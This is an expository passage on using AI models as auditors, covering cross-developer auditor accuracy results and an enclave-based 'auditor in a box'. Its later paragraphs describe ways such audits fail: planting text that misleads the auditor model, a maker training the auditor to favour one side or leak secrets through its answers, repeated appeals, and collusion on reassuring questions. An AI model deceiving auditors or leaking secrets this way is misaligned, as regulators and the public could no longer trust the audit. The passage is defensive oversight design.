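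Using another company's model as an auditor can help, but choosing the right one is difficult. Wang and colleagues tested auditors from five other companies on Qwen2.5-72B's answers to questions with four kinds of misleading hint. Without an auditor, Qwen got 80.5% right. The best single auditor, GPT-4o, raised this to 82.4%, and using the best auditor for each kind of hint raised it to 88.4%. The second method requires knowing in advance which kind of hint a question contains.

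The evidence against using auditors from the same family is limited, because the only such pair tested began with a much smaller Qwen model. Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee different behaviour either, since Qwen and GPT models were about as similar, on the measure used, as models from the same family. Comparing the auditing model's mistakes with the audited model's would therefore be a better way to judge the auditor's independence than comparing their developers.

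### A neutral model that reads both sides' secrets

Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation used a secure enclave to hide a model from an auditor and the auditor's questions from the model's developer. An enclave could also contain an AI model that reads secrets from both sides and releases only an answer in a form they have agreed on. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a developer trained its model on a secret set of test questions, but the developer won't hand over its training data and the regulator won't reveal the questions. They could agree on instructions for the enclave's model, which would compare the training data with the questions and release only "yes" or "no".

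An "auditor in a box" of this kind can't take a job with the developer later or sell what it has read. But both sides have to trust the enclave, and attackers sometimes extract information from such hardware. The regulator also has to trust the data, because an enclave can prove which program ran but not that the developer supplied its real training data. Connecting the enclave directly to the developer's systems would make it harder to substitute other data, though a human auditor would still have to return regularly to check the connection.

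Both sides must also trust the model in the box. If they can download and inspect it, the developer can practise on its own copy until it finds text that misleads the model, then add that text to its records. This is harder if the model's maker keeps it secret, but then both sides depend on the maker. A dishonest maker could train the model to favour one side, or to pass on a secret through its answers. Restricting each answer to one word limits how much it can leak. A majority vote among models from several makers would offer more protection, as long as the models don't share weaknesses.

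The model will sometimes wrongly flag an honest developer, so developers need a way to appeal. The developer could submit more evidence inside the enclave without revealing it to the regulator. But Strange Loop Canon's experiment suggests that letting developers reply will also lead to some approvals that the evidence doesn't justify. A log that recorded every appeal without revealing its contents would at least show whether a developer had kept appealing until one succeeded.

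The enclave protects the developer and the auditor from each other, but it doesn't protect the audience if the two are colluding. They can agree on a question they know will produce a reassuring answer, and the enclave will then certify that the model answered it exactly as instructed. To prevent this, the audience needs an independent reviewer to approve the question and the instructions before the model runs.
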